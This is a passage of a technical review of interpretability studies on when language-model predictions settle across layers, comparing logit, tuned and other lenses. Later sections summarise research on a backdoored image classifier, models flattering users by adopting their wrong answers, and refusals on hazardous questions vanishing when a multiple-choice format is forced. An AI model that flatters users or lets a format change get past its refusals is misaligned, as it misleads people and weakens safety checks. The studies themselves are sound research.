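| OLMo3-7B | Logit lens | 5.66 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| | J-lens | 6.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| | Order 0 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| | Order 1 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
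| | Order 2 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

For OLMo3's 32 layers, these shares correspond to an average saturation layer of about 28 or 29 with the logit lens and about 6 or 7 with order 1. The texts were 128 tokens long. Longer texts have more exchange between earlier positions, which order 1 misses, but with 1,024 tokens its divergence rose only to 0.25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) on SmolLM3 and 0.18 on OLMo3.

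The comparison reasonably leaves out the tuned lens, because it is trained to match the same output that is used for scoring here. But of the fixed maps, the tuned lens is the most likely to show the answer settling early, as it did in the Mars example, so the 0.11 in the table is not an upper limit for fixed lenses.

The J-lens's low score on next-token prediction has a different explanation, because it isn't built for that task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the low score "a feature rather than a defect", on the grounds that the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best expose the computation behind it. This argument accounts for most of the failed replication on GPT-2, but not for the J-lens's poor results there on tokens further ahead. On SmolLM3, the J-lens came much closer to the output than the logit lens did,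 so it doesn't always do worse on the next token. A saturation layer computed with the J-lens mostly shows where its readings switch from concepts to the next token, and the model may have computed the answer well before that.

### Why one map per layer falls behind

Gu and colleagues argue that a fixed lens could not match the model closely even if it were fitted perfectly. For any hidden state, they compute the direction in which a small move raises a given token's score fastest, relative to the average score. This direction changes with the context because the remaining layers attend to the rest of the text. A fixed lens has essentially one direction per token at each layer. If the best direction for "Canberra" is north in one context and east in another, the best compromise is north-east, 45 degrees off in both.

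With many contexts the compromise gets worse. Let $\hat b_1,\dots,\hat b_m$ be the model's directions for one token in $m$ contexts, each scaled to length one, and let $r$ be a lens's fixed direction, also of length one. The average cosine between them is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i r\cdot\hat b_i = r\cdot\bar b \le \|\bar b\| \approx \sqrt{\kappa},$$

where $\bar b$ is the mean of the model's directions and $\kappa$ is the average cosine between the directions in two different contexts. (The approximation holds for large $m$.) Halfway up the two models, this limit is 0.30 for SmolLM3 and 0.35 for OLMo3. A cosine of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. The logit lens was 75 degrees off at that depth in OLMo3 and the J-lens 77. Those angles correspond to cosines of about 0.26 and 0.22, so both lenses fell well short even of what a fixed direction could reach. Order 1 reached a cosine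 of 0.97 in both models.

The limit applies to directions, however, and a lens with poor directions can still give the right top token. The results for order 0 also suggest that context is only part of the problem. Order 0 uses no more of the surrounding text than a lens does, yet it raises the settled share on OLMo3 from 0.11 to 0.58. Order 1 adds only another 0.23, so most of the improvement comes from running the model's own feed-forward steps instead of a single linear map.

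Tied embeddings may explain part of the logit lens's problems on SmolLM3. SmolLM3 uses the same matrix to look up input token vectors and to score output tokens, so a newly looked-up vector tends to score highest on its own token. Before the first layer, the logit lens returned the input token at most positions in SmolLM3 and almost never in OLMo3, which has separate matrices. The gap between lenses and frames was also wider in SmolLM3, but the two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that tying is the cause.

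The last column of the table shows how useful these readings would be for an exit rule. Gu and colleagues tested a rule that exits when the top token's probability reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold on half of their texts so that the exit agreed with the full model 95% of the time, then tested it on the other half. With the lenses, the rule skipped at most 4% of the layers, or about one layer in OLMo3. One reason is poor calibration. On SmolLM3, the logit lens's confidence was off by 63 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points for the model's own output.

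A lens is also a poor guide to how much each layer contributed to the answer. Gu and colleagues removed what one layer had added at one position, finished the run and measured how much the predicted token's score changed. The change in the logit lens's score for that token correlated only weakly with this effect, at 0.08 on SmolLM3 and 0.14 on OLMo3. For order 1, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.90. A lens's top token can therefore change at a layer that contributed little to the answer.

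### How much of the answer does the reading compute?

Order 1 does well by running nearly all the rest of the model. Before the first layer, a hidden state is only the vector that the model looked up for one token. Yet an order-1 reading of that state gives the model's final top token at 42% of positions in SmolLM3 and 39% in OLMo3. Gu and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that order 1 doesn't simply reproduce the output. The figures also indicate how much the reading relies on computation from later layers, because the model itself has computed nothing at that point.

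Decoding methods differ in how much they rely on the later layers' computation. The extended logit lens that Belrose and colleagues tested runs one of the model's real layers. A lens fitted by regression runs none, but *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that it still learns what the later layers usually compute. At the extreme, a frame of infinite order gives the model's output at every layer, so every prediction counts as settled before layer 1.

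A general result explains why there is no natural place to stop. The data-processing inequality, which *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* applies to the model's last step, implies that a computation cannot add information about the correct answer that its input lacked. The model computes its output from the states $S_\ell$ of all positions at layer $\ell$, so

$$H(Z \mid S_\ell) \le H(Z \mid \text{output}),$$

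where $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the correct answer $Z$ that remains once we know $X$. This holds even at layer 0, where $S_0$ is just the prompt in vector form. A powerful enough method could therefore always read the answer from the prompt, and the model itself is one such method. Asking for the earliest layer where the answer is "in" the states makes sense only after we limit what the reader may do.

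With such a limit, the settling layer is well defined. From that layer on, the computation that the reading omits no longer changes the top token. The logit lens omits everything above the layer being read. Order 0 omits all further exchange between positions, and order 1 omits only the exchange among earlier positions. SimLens omits every position except two, so its result on ARC suggests that, by layer 18 of LLaMA-7B, those two positions hold about as much information about the question as the model needs.

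The "Guardian" example can be interpreted the same way. Order 1 gave "Times" at layer 12 and "Guardian" at layer 16. Both readings ran all the remaining layers, so the difference must come from information passed between the earlier words in layers 13 to 16. Gu and colleagues conclude that the state at layer 12 already held both newspaper titles, but the frame also runs 20 layers of feed-forward steps above that state, which may have supplied them.

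The same doubt applies to their strongest evidence that order 1 reflects how the model uses a state. They replaced the state at one position with another real state from the same layer and measured how much the output changed. The difference between the order-1 readings of the two states predicted the size of that change well, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, compared with at most 0.28 for the lenses. This shows that order 1 approximates the remaining layers well, which is expected because it runs most of them, but it doesn't show that the answer was already present in the state.

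Reading a state through the remaining layers also takes extra computation. Order 1 runs two streams through those layers, one for the position itself and one for the earlier positions, so reading every layer of OLMo3 takes about as much computation as 33 ordinary runs. The reading has already run the 42% of layers that the exit "skips". SimExit can save time because it continues with only two tokens.

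These differences also affect comparisons between stages of training. From the earliest trained checkpoint to the final model, the logit lens's average agreement with the final top token fell from 0.21 to 0.04 on SmolLM3 and from 0.27 to 0.15 on OLMo3. Judged by the logit lens alone, the models would seem to settle later as training progressed. But Order 1 agreed with the top token at least 85% of the time at every trained checkpoint. Gu and colleagues attribute the logit lens's decline to the middle layers' directions moving away from those of the unembedding.

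## How early do predictions stop changing, and for which tokens?

Even with a single lens, tokens settle at very different depths. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives three examples from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", the token "Lincoln" is the top prediction from the first layer on. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the eleventh layer. In a sentence about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the twelfth.

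Gupta and colleagues studied this variation in four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In the overall pattern, which they call "guess-then-refine", the early layers predict very common tokens, and later layers replace most of them with tokens that fit the context.

### Common words first

They gave each model passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to read its prediction of the next token at every layer. They also ranked each model's vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the top thousand make up 35% to 40%.

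At Pythia's first layer, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of the readings, compared with about a third at the output. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first in about 10% of early readings, and in roughly four times as many at the output. Across the models, later layers replaced about 60% to 80% of the early top-ranked tokens. For Pythia's first layer, they replaced almost 80% of those among the ten most common tokens and close to 100% of those outside the thousand most common.

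Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers favor very common tokens because those are the best guess when little information is available. At that point, attention has brought in little of the context, and the state has not yet passed through the middle layers, where models store much of their factual knowledge.

Still, about 20% of common early choices last until the output, which is probably more than blind guessing would give. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the text, so a lens that always predicted "the" would probably agree with the output well under 20% of the time. Some of the lasting choices may be like "Lincoln", which the current token alone is enough to predict. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure for two models with 32 billion parameters. Its own lens ranked the eventual token first about 20% of the time at layer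 1, while the logit lens almost never identified it until the last phase of the computation.

### Does the model guess, or does the lens?

When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the early layers, they saw the opposite pattern, with mostly rare tokens as the top predictions. They attributed this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. Nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the thousand most common tokens, so a meaningless prediction will usually be a rare token. But the tuned lens defaults to common tokens when a state holds little information.

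They ran two tests to see whether the tuned lens creates the frequency effect. The first compared each token's average probability in the early readings with its average at the output. These averages matched closely for the tuned lens, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. The match is weak evidence, because the tuned lens is trained towards it. A lens that did not use the state and always returned the model's average output would pass perfectly, and its top token would always be a common one.

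For the second test, they trained a new tuned lens for Pythia and cut the weight of "the" in its training by a factor of 1,000. In the early readings, "the" was still the second most frequent top token. This is better evidence, because a lens that had only learned to repeat common tokens should mostly have stopped giving "the". However, the test covers only one token, and the lens may raise "the" along with other common words that have similar rows in the unembedding.

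They also argue that a bias of the lens would show up at every layer, because the maps for all layers have the same training objective. But a lens relies less on its default prediction as the states become more informative, so such a bias would fade with depth. The early readings show that the lens can recover little about the eventual token from these states. It is less certain whether the model itself is predicting "the" at that point.

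### Multiple choice, facts and parts of speech

Gupta and colleagues then looked at three kinds of prediction to see which need more layers. In the first case study, the models chose from a fixed set of answers in four tasks, including MMLU, an exam with options A to D, and a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative". Each prompt began with four solved examples. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the models chose among them later. On MMLU, Pythia's leading option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

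A lens can therefore agree with the output fairly often before the model has settled on an answer. Suppose half of the reviews are positive and the model classifies all of them correctly. A lens that always gives "positive" would have a flip rate of only 50% without using any information about the reviews. With so few options, we need to compare a flip rate with that of a fixed answer to interpret it.

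To find the layer where a model changes from collecting options to choosing among them, they took the first layer at which the top tokens were exactly the valid options. The result agreed well with their patching experiment in three of the models, but not in Llama3-8B. There the lens placed the change too late, because the top ranks also contained "neutral", which was not an option, and sometimes a lower-case letter in place of a capital.

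The second case study used factual questions with answers of one to three tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty. One-token answers first ranked top at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. In longer answers, the first token didn't rank top until about layer 25 in both models, but the tokens after it did so at much earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token ranked top at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

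The model needs little computation to predict "City" once "New York" is in the text. The gap between one-token answers and the first token of longer ones is harder to explain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. Another possibility is that multi-token names tend to be rarer, since tokenisers usually reserve single tokens for common words, and rarer facts may be harder to recall. The averages also cover different sets of questions. For Pythia's three-token answers, the first-token average covers 409 prompts and the third-token average covers 924.

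These results are for correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers, though the second token of a two-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first.

The third case study sorted predicted words by part of speech, using 100,000 prefixes for each category and model. In both Pythia and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" and "a" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also reached the top early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

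As a check, Gupta and colleagues measured how often exiting at each layer would give the same token as the full model. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words. Early exits also matched the later tokens of a fact much more often than its first token. Unlike an average layer, these match rates measure how often the readings agree with the output. But the exits used the same tuned lens, so they are not independent evidence that the lens reads the states correctly.

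The fact that function words settle early isn't enough to make it safe to exit when an early layer predicts one. As an invented example, suppose that at an early layer the lens gives "the" for 50 of 100 predictions. The model's final output is "the" in ten cases, and nine of these are among the 50. The lens therefore gave "the" early in 90% of the cases where it was the final output, but a rule that exits whenever the early reading is "the" would be wrong in 41 of 50 cases. An exit rule has to act before the final output is available, so it can use the early settling of function words only if it can also identify which early readings of "the" will last.

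### What the two halves of a model do

Gupta and colleagues' division between early proposals and later choices partly fits an earlier account by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, although interfering with the first layer was disastrous. From this and other measurements, they proposed four stages:

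1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up features of the text, such as its sentiment or the facts it calls for, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the output.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens act together, and the reading moves towards the output.
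4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower tokens' scores outnumber those that raise them, and the model adjusts its final distribution.

In both accounts, the model does most of the work of choosing a token in the second half of its layers. In the early layers, Lad and colleagues find almost no prediction, while Gupta and colleagues find predictions of common words. At least part of this difference comes from the lenses, because Lad and colleagues used the logit lens and Gupta and colleagues the tuned lens. Lad and colleagues also averaged their results over a million tokens, which they acknowledge may hide what happens to particular classes of token. Determiners are a likely example, since they become the tuned lens's top prediction at about layer 5, when the average logit-lens reading has barely changed.

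In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the same division by measuring what each layer contributes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's update relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle. They also skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it had little effect on what later layers computed. It also hardly affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Logit-lens readings began to approach the output quickly from about the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the current token, which they consider an inefficient use of half the model.

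Some decline in relative contribution is expected because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, the state after $\ell$ layers would have length $\sqrt{\ell}$. The next layer's relative contribution would be $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which is a half after 4 layers and an eighth after 64, even though every layer adds something new. This decline is smooth, so it does not explain a sharp drop in the middle layers.

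Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how badly accumulation can mislead. Their measure compares the states at every pair of layers and converts the similarities into an effective number of distinct states. For a model of $L$ layers in which every update is equally large and unrelated to the others, the measure gives

$$\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2. Of the 16 models they measured, 15 scored 20% to 44% below this reference, largely because the updates of different layers resemble each other. A score below 2 is therefore no evidence that a model uses only two of its layers.

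*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers make small, similar updates instead of building new abstractions on one another's results. It compares this to averaging many estimates, with each additional one reducing the error a little. This is close to the "ensembling" of Lad and colleagues. It would mean that each late layer is useful even if the model could do without any single one of them.

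### Do harder problems take more layers?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for more complex predictions. Csordás and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. They gave every layer $\ell$ an importance $e_\ell$, based on how much skipping it changed the model's computations and outputs at later tokens, and calculated an average depth

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

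The value of $d$ did not rise with the difficulty level of mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. It would have risen if harder problems relied more on late layers.

The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues asked when a particular token becomes the top prediction, while $d$ measures which layers matter for the tokens that follow. Late layers hardly affect later tokens, so $d$ could miss a hard prediction about the current token that the model settles in those layers.

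Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also found that task difficulty had no clear effect on effective depth in Qwen2.5 models, using tasks from everyday sentence completion to competition mathematics. But their results depend much more on the measure than on the task. In Qwen2.5-32B, updates started to strengthen what was already in the residual stream, instead of erasing it, 69% to 73% of the way through the model. The logit lens's top five tokens began to overlap clearly with the model's own at 94% to 97%. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their lens-based measures are somewhat unstable.

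A cleaner test needs single-token answers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used short family stories. A story might say that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model must then complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories required the model to combine two to ten relationships.

In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer however long the chain was. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to appear several layers earlier for short chains. The total probability of all family words also rose earlier for short chains, so the difference isn't only because the models got more of the easy stories right. Patching showed that the models generally began to combine information across words at earlier layers when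 the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for these pretrained models limited, but it suggests that averaging over every token of an answer can hide an effect of difficulty.

### Why averages flatter early readings

*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) finds that, across languages, a small number of function words make up a disproportionate share of text. In Gupta and colleagues' data, ten distinct tokens account for about a third of Pythia's predictions. An average over all tokens therefore mostly reflects how soon a model settles on words like "the", and a decision that takes up one token barely affects the average.

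Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer in which one token gives the verdict. At the middle layer, the lens prediction already matches the model's final choice for 48 of 60 function words and punctuation marks and 13 of 39 content words, but not for the verdict. The average agreement is 61%. It would be 62% if the verdict matched too, so readers can learn almost nothing from the average about the token that matters most.

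*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows this contrast as GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model with 36 layers, answers a science question. The logit lens readings for words such as "and" and "is" came close to the output at fairly shallow layers, while those for the numbers after "+" or "=" and for the answers, "13" and "(D)", did so only at deep layers. The logit lens gives common words too little probability in early layers, which would tend to make function words settle late. They still settled first, as they did with the tuned lens, so the order is unlikely to come from the tuned lens's preference for common words, although this is only one response.

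When the model repeated "13", the token also surfaced at earlier layers than it had the first time. Restating an answer therefore adds early-settling tokens to the average, even though the model worked out the answer before first stating it.

Repetition can also affect comparisons between models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to find the saturation layer of each token that six open models wrote. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in every model except Llama. But Llama-3.1-8B, the only one of the six with no training after pretraining, tended to repeat itself. One run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, which may partly explain why Llama's tokens settled earlier.

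Studies that follow only the answer avoid this problem. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the answer's probability was near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle of the network and often jumped near the end. The logit lens may exaggerate how late this happens, but the contrast with function words is large. The oracle of Schuster and colleagues needed an average of only 1.53 of eight layers per token to write summaries, but that average includes commas and words like "the", so the names and figures may have needed many more layers.

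## When do later layers overturn an earlier answer?

Later layers mostly improve on early predictions, as when "moon" replaces "planet". Sometimes, though, an intermediate layer decodes to the right answer and the final output is wrong. Later layers may have overridden an answer the model had already computed, or the lens may have picked up a candidate that appeared briefly and never influenced the output. Few experiments can tell these two cases apart.

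### Overthinking in image classifiers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, used "overthinking" to describe image classifiers that reach the right answer before their last layer. They attached six small classifiers at points between 15% and 90% of the way through a network's computation and trained each to label the image. One network, VGG-16, sorted small photographs into 200 classes with 59% accuracy. For another 16% of the images, at least one of the six internal classifiers was right and the final one was wrong. One such image showed a banana, which the first classifier recognised from its overall shape. The final classifier relied on details at the banana's exposed top and answered "ice cream".

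The 16% is a generous count because any of six internal classifiers could get an image right. These classifiers were probes trained on the correct labels, and the network never used their predictions. In these cases, their correct predictions had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

Later layers corrected wrong answers far more often than they overturned right ones. The first internal classifier was right on 24% of the images. For 3% of all images, it was right but the network's final answer was wrong. From these figures and the final accuracy, we calculate that about 38% of the images went from wrong at the first classifier to right at the end.

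Kaya and colleagues also tested a backdoored network, which an attacker had trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%.

### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the same effect in language models. Their prompts gave up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, then a new case. In the false version, they swapped the labels consistently, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They applied the logit lens to 11 models on 14 datasets, for tasks such as judging sentiment and sorting news by topic.

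In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. After that, it kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. This split began at roughly the same depth on almost every dataset. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, it began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two.

Halawi and colleagues removed the late layers entirely, only their attention heads, or only their MLPs to find out which components caused the fall. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention step. The late layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The figures are average accuracies in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

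| Model | Examples | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| | True | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| | True | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| | True | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

The effect is clear in GPT-J, where removing the late attention heads helps about as much as removing the late layers, but stopping early recovers only about 10 of the 28 points lost with false examples. In GPT-NeoX, the gain is within the margin of error. The effect also varies with the wording of the prompt. On one sentiment dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with false examples rose and then fell in ten of 15 prompt formats. Four formats didn't show this pattern, and in the remaining one GPT-J did poorly even with true examples.

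Halawi and colleagues suspected that the gap in accuracy between prompts with correctly and incorrectly labelled examples came partly from attention heads that copy the labels of similar examples. They scored each head in GPT-J by how much more attention it paid to labels that followed items of the same class than to other labels. They computed these scores on a toy task only, then set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads to zero. This narrowed the gap by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correctly labelled. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads also raised the model's score for the false label much more than its score for the correct one.

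Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer measurements with the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M and on GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, models on which the logit lens works poorly. With falsely labeled examples, accuracy in all three models peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the output. The task had three possible answers, so the peaks were only about 7 to 12 percentage points above chance. The fall to chance also means that the models didn't simply adopt the false labels, since a model that always copied them would score zero.

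### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a stronger claim about a simpler task. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer was always 1, 2 or 3. The models did little better than chance. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

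Yet linear probes recovered the right count from the hidden state at the last token of the word, with over 80% accuracy at most layers. The probes also worked when the model's answer was wrong, and on words they had not seen in training. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count and that later components suppress it.

They traced the suppression with the logit lens in two models. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 percentage points of it to the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9 points to the attention heads in the last layer and 8 points to the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounts for nearly all of it, at about 7.5 points. The pattern was similar in larger models and in versions trained to follow instructions.

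Both parts of this argument have problems. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe for "p" only has to recover how many times "p" occurs in the word, but the model must also identify which letter the prompt asks about and bring the count to the last position of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at that position were consistently less than 80% accurate, so part of the failure may come from information that never fully reaches it, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge.

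Their measure of suppression is also hard to interpret. It is the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right one, averaged over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, so it has to be positive at the output. Suppose the right count is 2 but the model answers 1. If the lens gives both "1" and "2" a probability of 0.01 at some layer, and the output gives "1" 0.5 and "2" 0.2, the measure rises from 0 to 0.3. This looks like suppression, although the probability of the right answer has increased twentyfold.

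Datta and colleagues found only weak support when they intervened on the models. They took pairs of prompts with different counts and moved hidden states from one run into the other. No attention layer restored more than about 5% of the difference between the two runs, although one late head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently made the result worse, by 10% to 15%. They used only pairs where the model already preferred the right count on the first prompt, so they tested the model's successes rather than the failures covered by the lens results. They did not test whether removing the blamed components from a failing run would produce the right count.

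### Did the model override its own answer?

Suppose a lens gives "Canberra" at layer 5 but the model outputs "Sydney". If a later component overrode Canberra, removing that component should bring Canberra back. But Canberra might also return because the remaining layers compute it again. To rule this out, we would have to erase whatever favours Canberra at layer 5, remove the later component again and check that Canberra no longer returns. If erasing it makes no difference, the output didn't depend on what the lens read at layer 5.

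Halawi and colleagues carried out the first half of this test. Removing five copying heads restored a good part of the lost accuracy, which is the best evidence here that late components can displace a correct answer. They also found a sign that the early predictions relied on what the model learned in training. On the sentiment dataset, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which mean nothing without the examples. Intermediate layers then did no better than chance, so their earlier success must have depended on the ordinary meaning of the label words.

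However, the early predictions may have had very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues used a calibrated accuracy to correct for a model's general preference for some labels. On a two-way task, it counts a prediction as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset. A lens that gives "Positive" 0.010 on good reviews and 0.008 on bad ones would score perfectly, even if some unrelated word always ranked first. Such a score shows that the state can separate good reviews from bad ones, but not that the model was about to give the right answer. Without calibration, accuracy at some of the early layers dropped to chance, though stopping early still often beat the full model.

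The output also may not have been a mistake. After 40 examples that consistently label vegetables as "sport", the best continuation is arguably "sport". The late heads may be identifying which labelling the prompt uses, which a model also needs to do when the examples are labelled correctly.

### Flattery and refusal

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how models come to agree with a user's mistake. They added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice exam questions. Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the question alone, the logit lens showed a preference for the right answer developing at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion added, the preference moved towards the user's answer at the same depth, and the right answer never gained a strong lead for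 later layers to overturn.

Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their logit lens readings fit better with the user's opinion preventing the right answer from forming, though the lens might have missed an earlier preference for that answer. Their patching experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They replaced the state after layer 32 with the one from the run without the opinion, and agreement with the user fell. But layer 32 is this model's last, so the replacement just substitutes the other run's answer.

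Refusals can also disappear without a late reversal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model refused many of them when it had to answer in its own words, but almost none when it had to choose a letter from A to D. With open questions, the tuned lens showed the first token of a refusal gaining probability from about layer 11. With multiple choice, that token's probability stayed near zero at every layer, and the correct letter's probability rose sharply at layers 15 to 18.

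The lens may exaggerate this contrast, because Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate one for each format. A lens trained only on multiple-choice prompts learns to predict letters, so it would give refusals almost no probability by default. A second measurement avoids this problem. They subtracted the average state for answered prompts from the average for refused ones, and compared the resulting direction with the states at layer 11. For questions the model usually refused in open form, the cosine with this direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. So the multiple-choice versions seem to have triggered little refusal in the first place.

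They also removed the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's probability rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The answer-selecting heads therefore compete with refusal, but removing them restores very little of it. They measured refusal by the probability of a token such as "I", which can also begin other kinds of answer.

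In models that reason in text, a refusal can also weaken from one token to the next. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal signal for refusal dropped sharply at the first token such models wrote in response to harmful requests. Forcing one 8-billion-parameter model to begin with a safety-related word such as "Safety" cut its rate of unsafe answers from 37.4% to 4.5%, so the first token does influence the outcome. But the models usually began with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they went on to refuse, so such an opening doesn't mean a model has settled on complying. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a similar drop at the end of the reasoning and traces it partly to attention heads that work against refusal.

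### Suppression in ordinary recall

Late layers also lower the probability of right answers when the model is working normally. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that parts of the last layer in the smallest GPT-2 reduced the probability of the correct capital when the prompt named a country. The paper explains this as a way to prevent overconfidence, but calls the explanation anecdotal for the last MLP because it tested the idea only on GPT-2 models. The right answer can lose probability and still come first, as Canberra did in the earlier example, falling from 0.92 to 0.80.

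Some suppression is necessary for a correct output. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers, which the model has to list one at a time. The models raised the scores of all the answers and lowered the scores of those they had already given. If a model has just written "Sydney" in a list of Australian cities, "Sydney" is still a true answer but would be the wrong next word. A lens might still show it in a late layer before "Melbourne" replaces it.

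Information can also fade without any component acting against it. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) used probes to read a chemical element's group in the periodic table from prompts that asked for its atomic number. The probes did well up to the intermediate layers and much worse in the later ones. According to the paper, the later layers don't keep related facts active if they aren't needed to predict the next token. So a fall in a probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model has suppressed an answer.

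### How common are reversals in ordinary use?

Most of the experiments on language models were designed to produce errors, using false examples, wrong opinions or a task the models can hardly do. The true examples in Halawi and colleagues' study are closer to ordinary use. Halawi and colleagues report that even with these examples, stopping at the layer where the two curves separate improved accuracy on most datasets. But in the averages above, removing the late layers changed accuracy with true examples by at most 1.5 points, and slightly lowered it in two of the three models.

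Averages like these show only the net effect. GPT-J's accuracy with true examples was 64.0% without its late layers and 65.5% with them. The late layers could have corrected 1.5% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 11.5% and spoiled 10%. Counting reversals requires following each case separately, as Kaya and colleagues did for images. On ordinary photographs, an internal prediction was right but the output was wrong for 4% of images on their easiest task and for 13% and 14% on the two harder ones.

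Research on factual recall has not filled this gap for language models. When a model gave a wrong fact, Gupta and colleagues used another language model to find where the false answer began and ended in the output, then tracked that answer's rank through the layers. This shows when the wrong answer came to rank first, but not whether the right answer had ranked above it earlier.

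## Does the model itself use what a lens reads?

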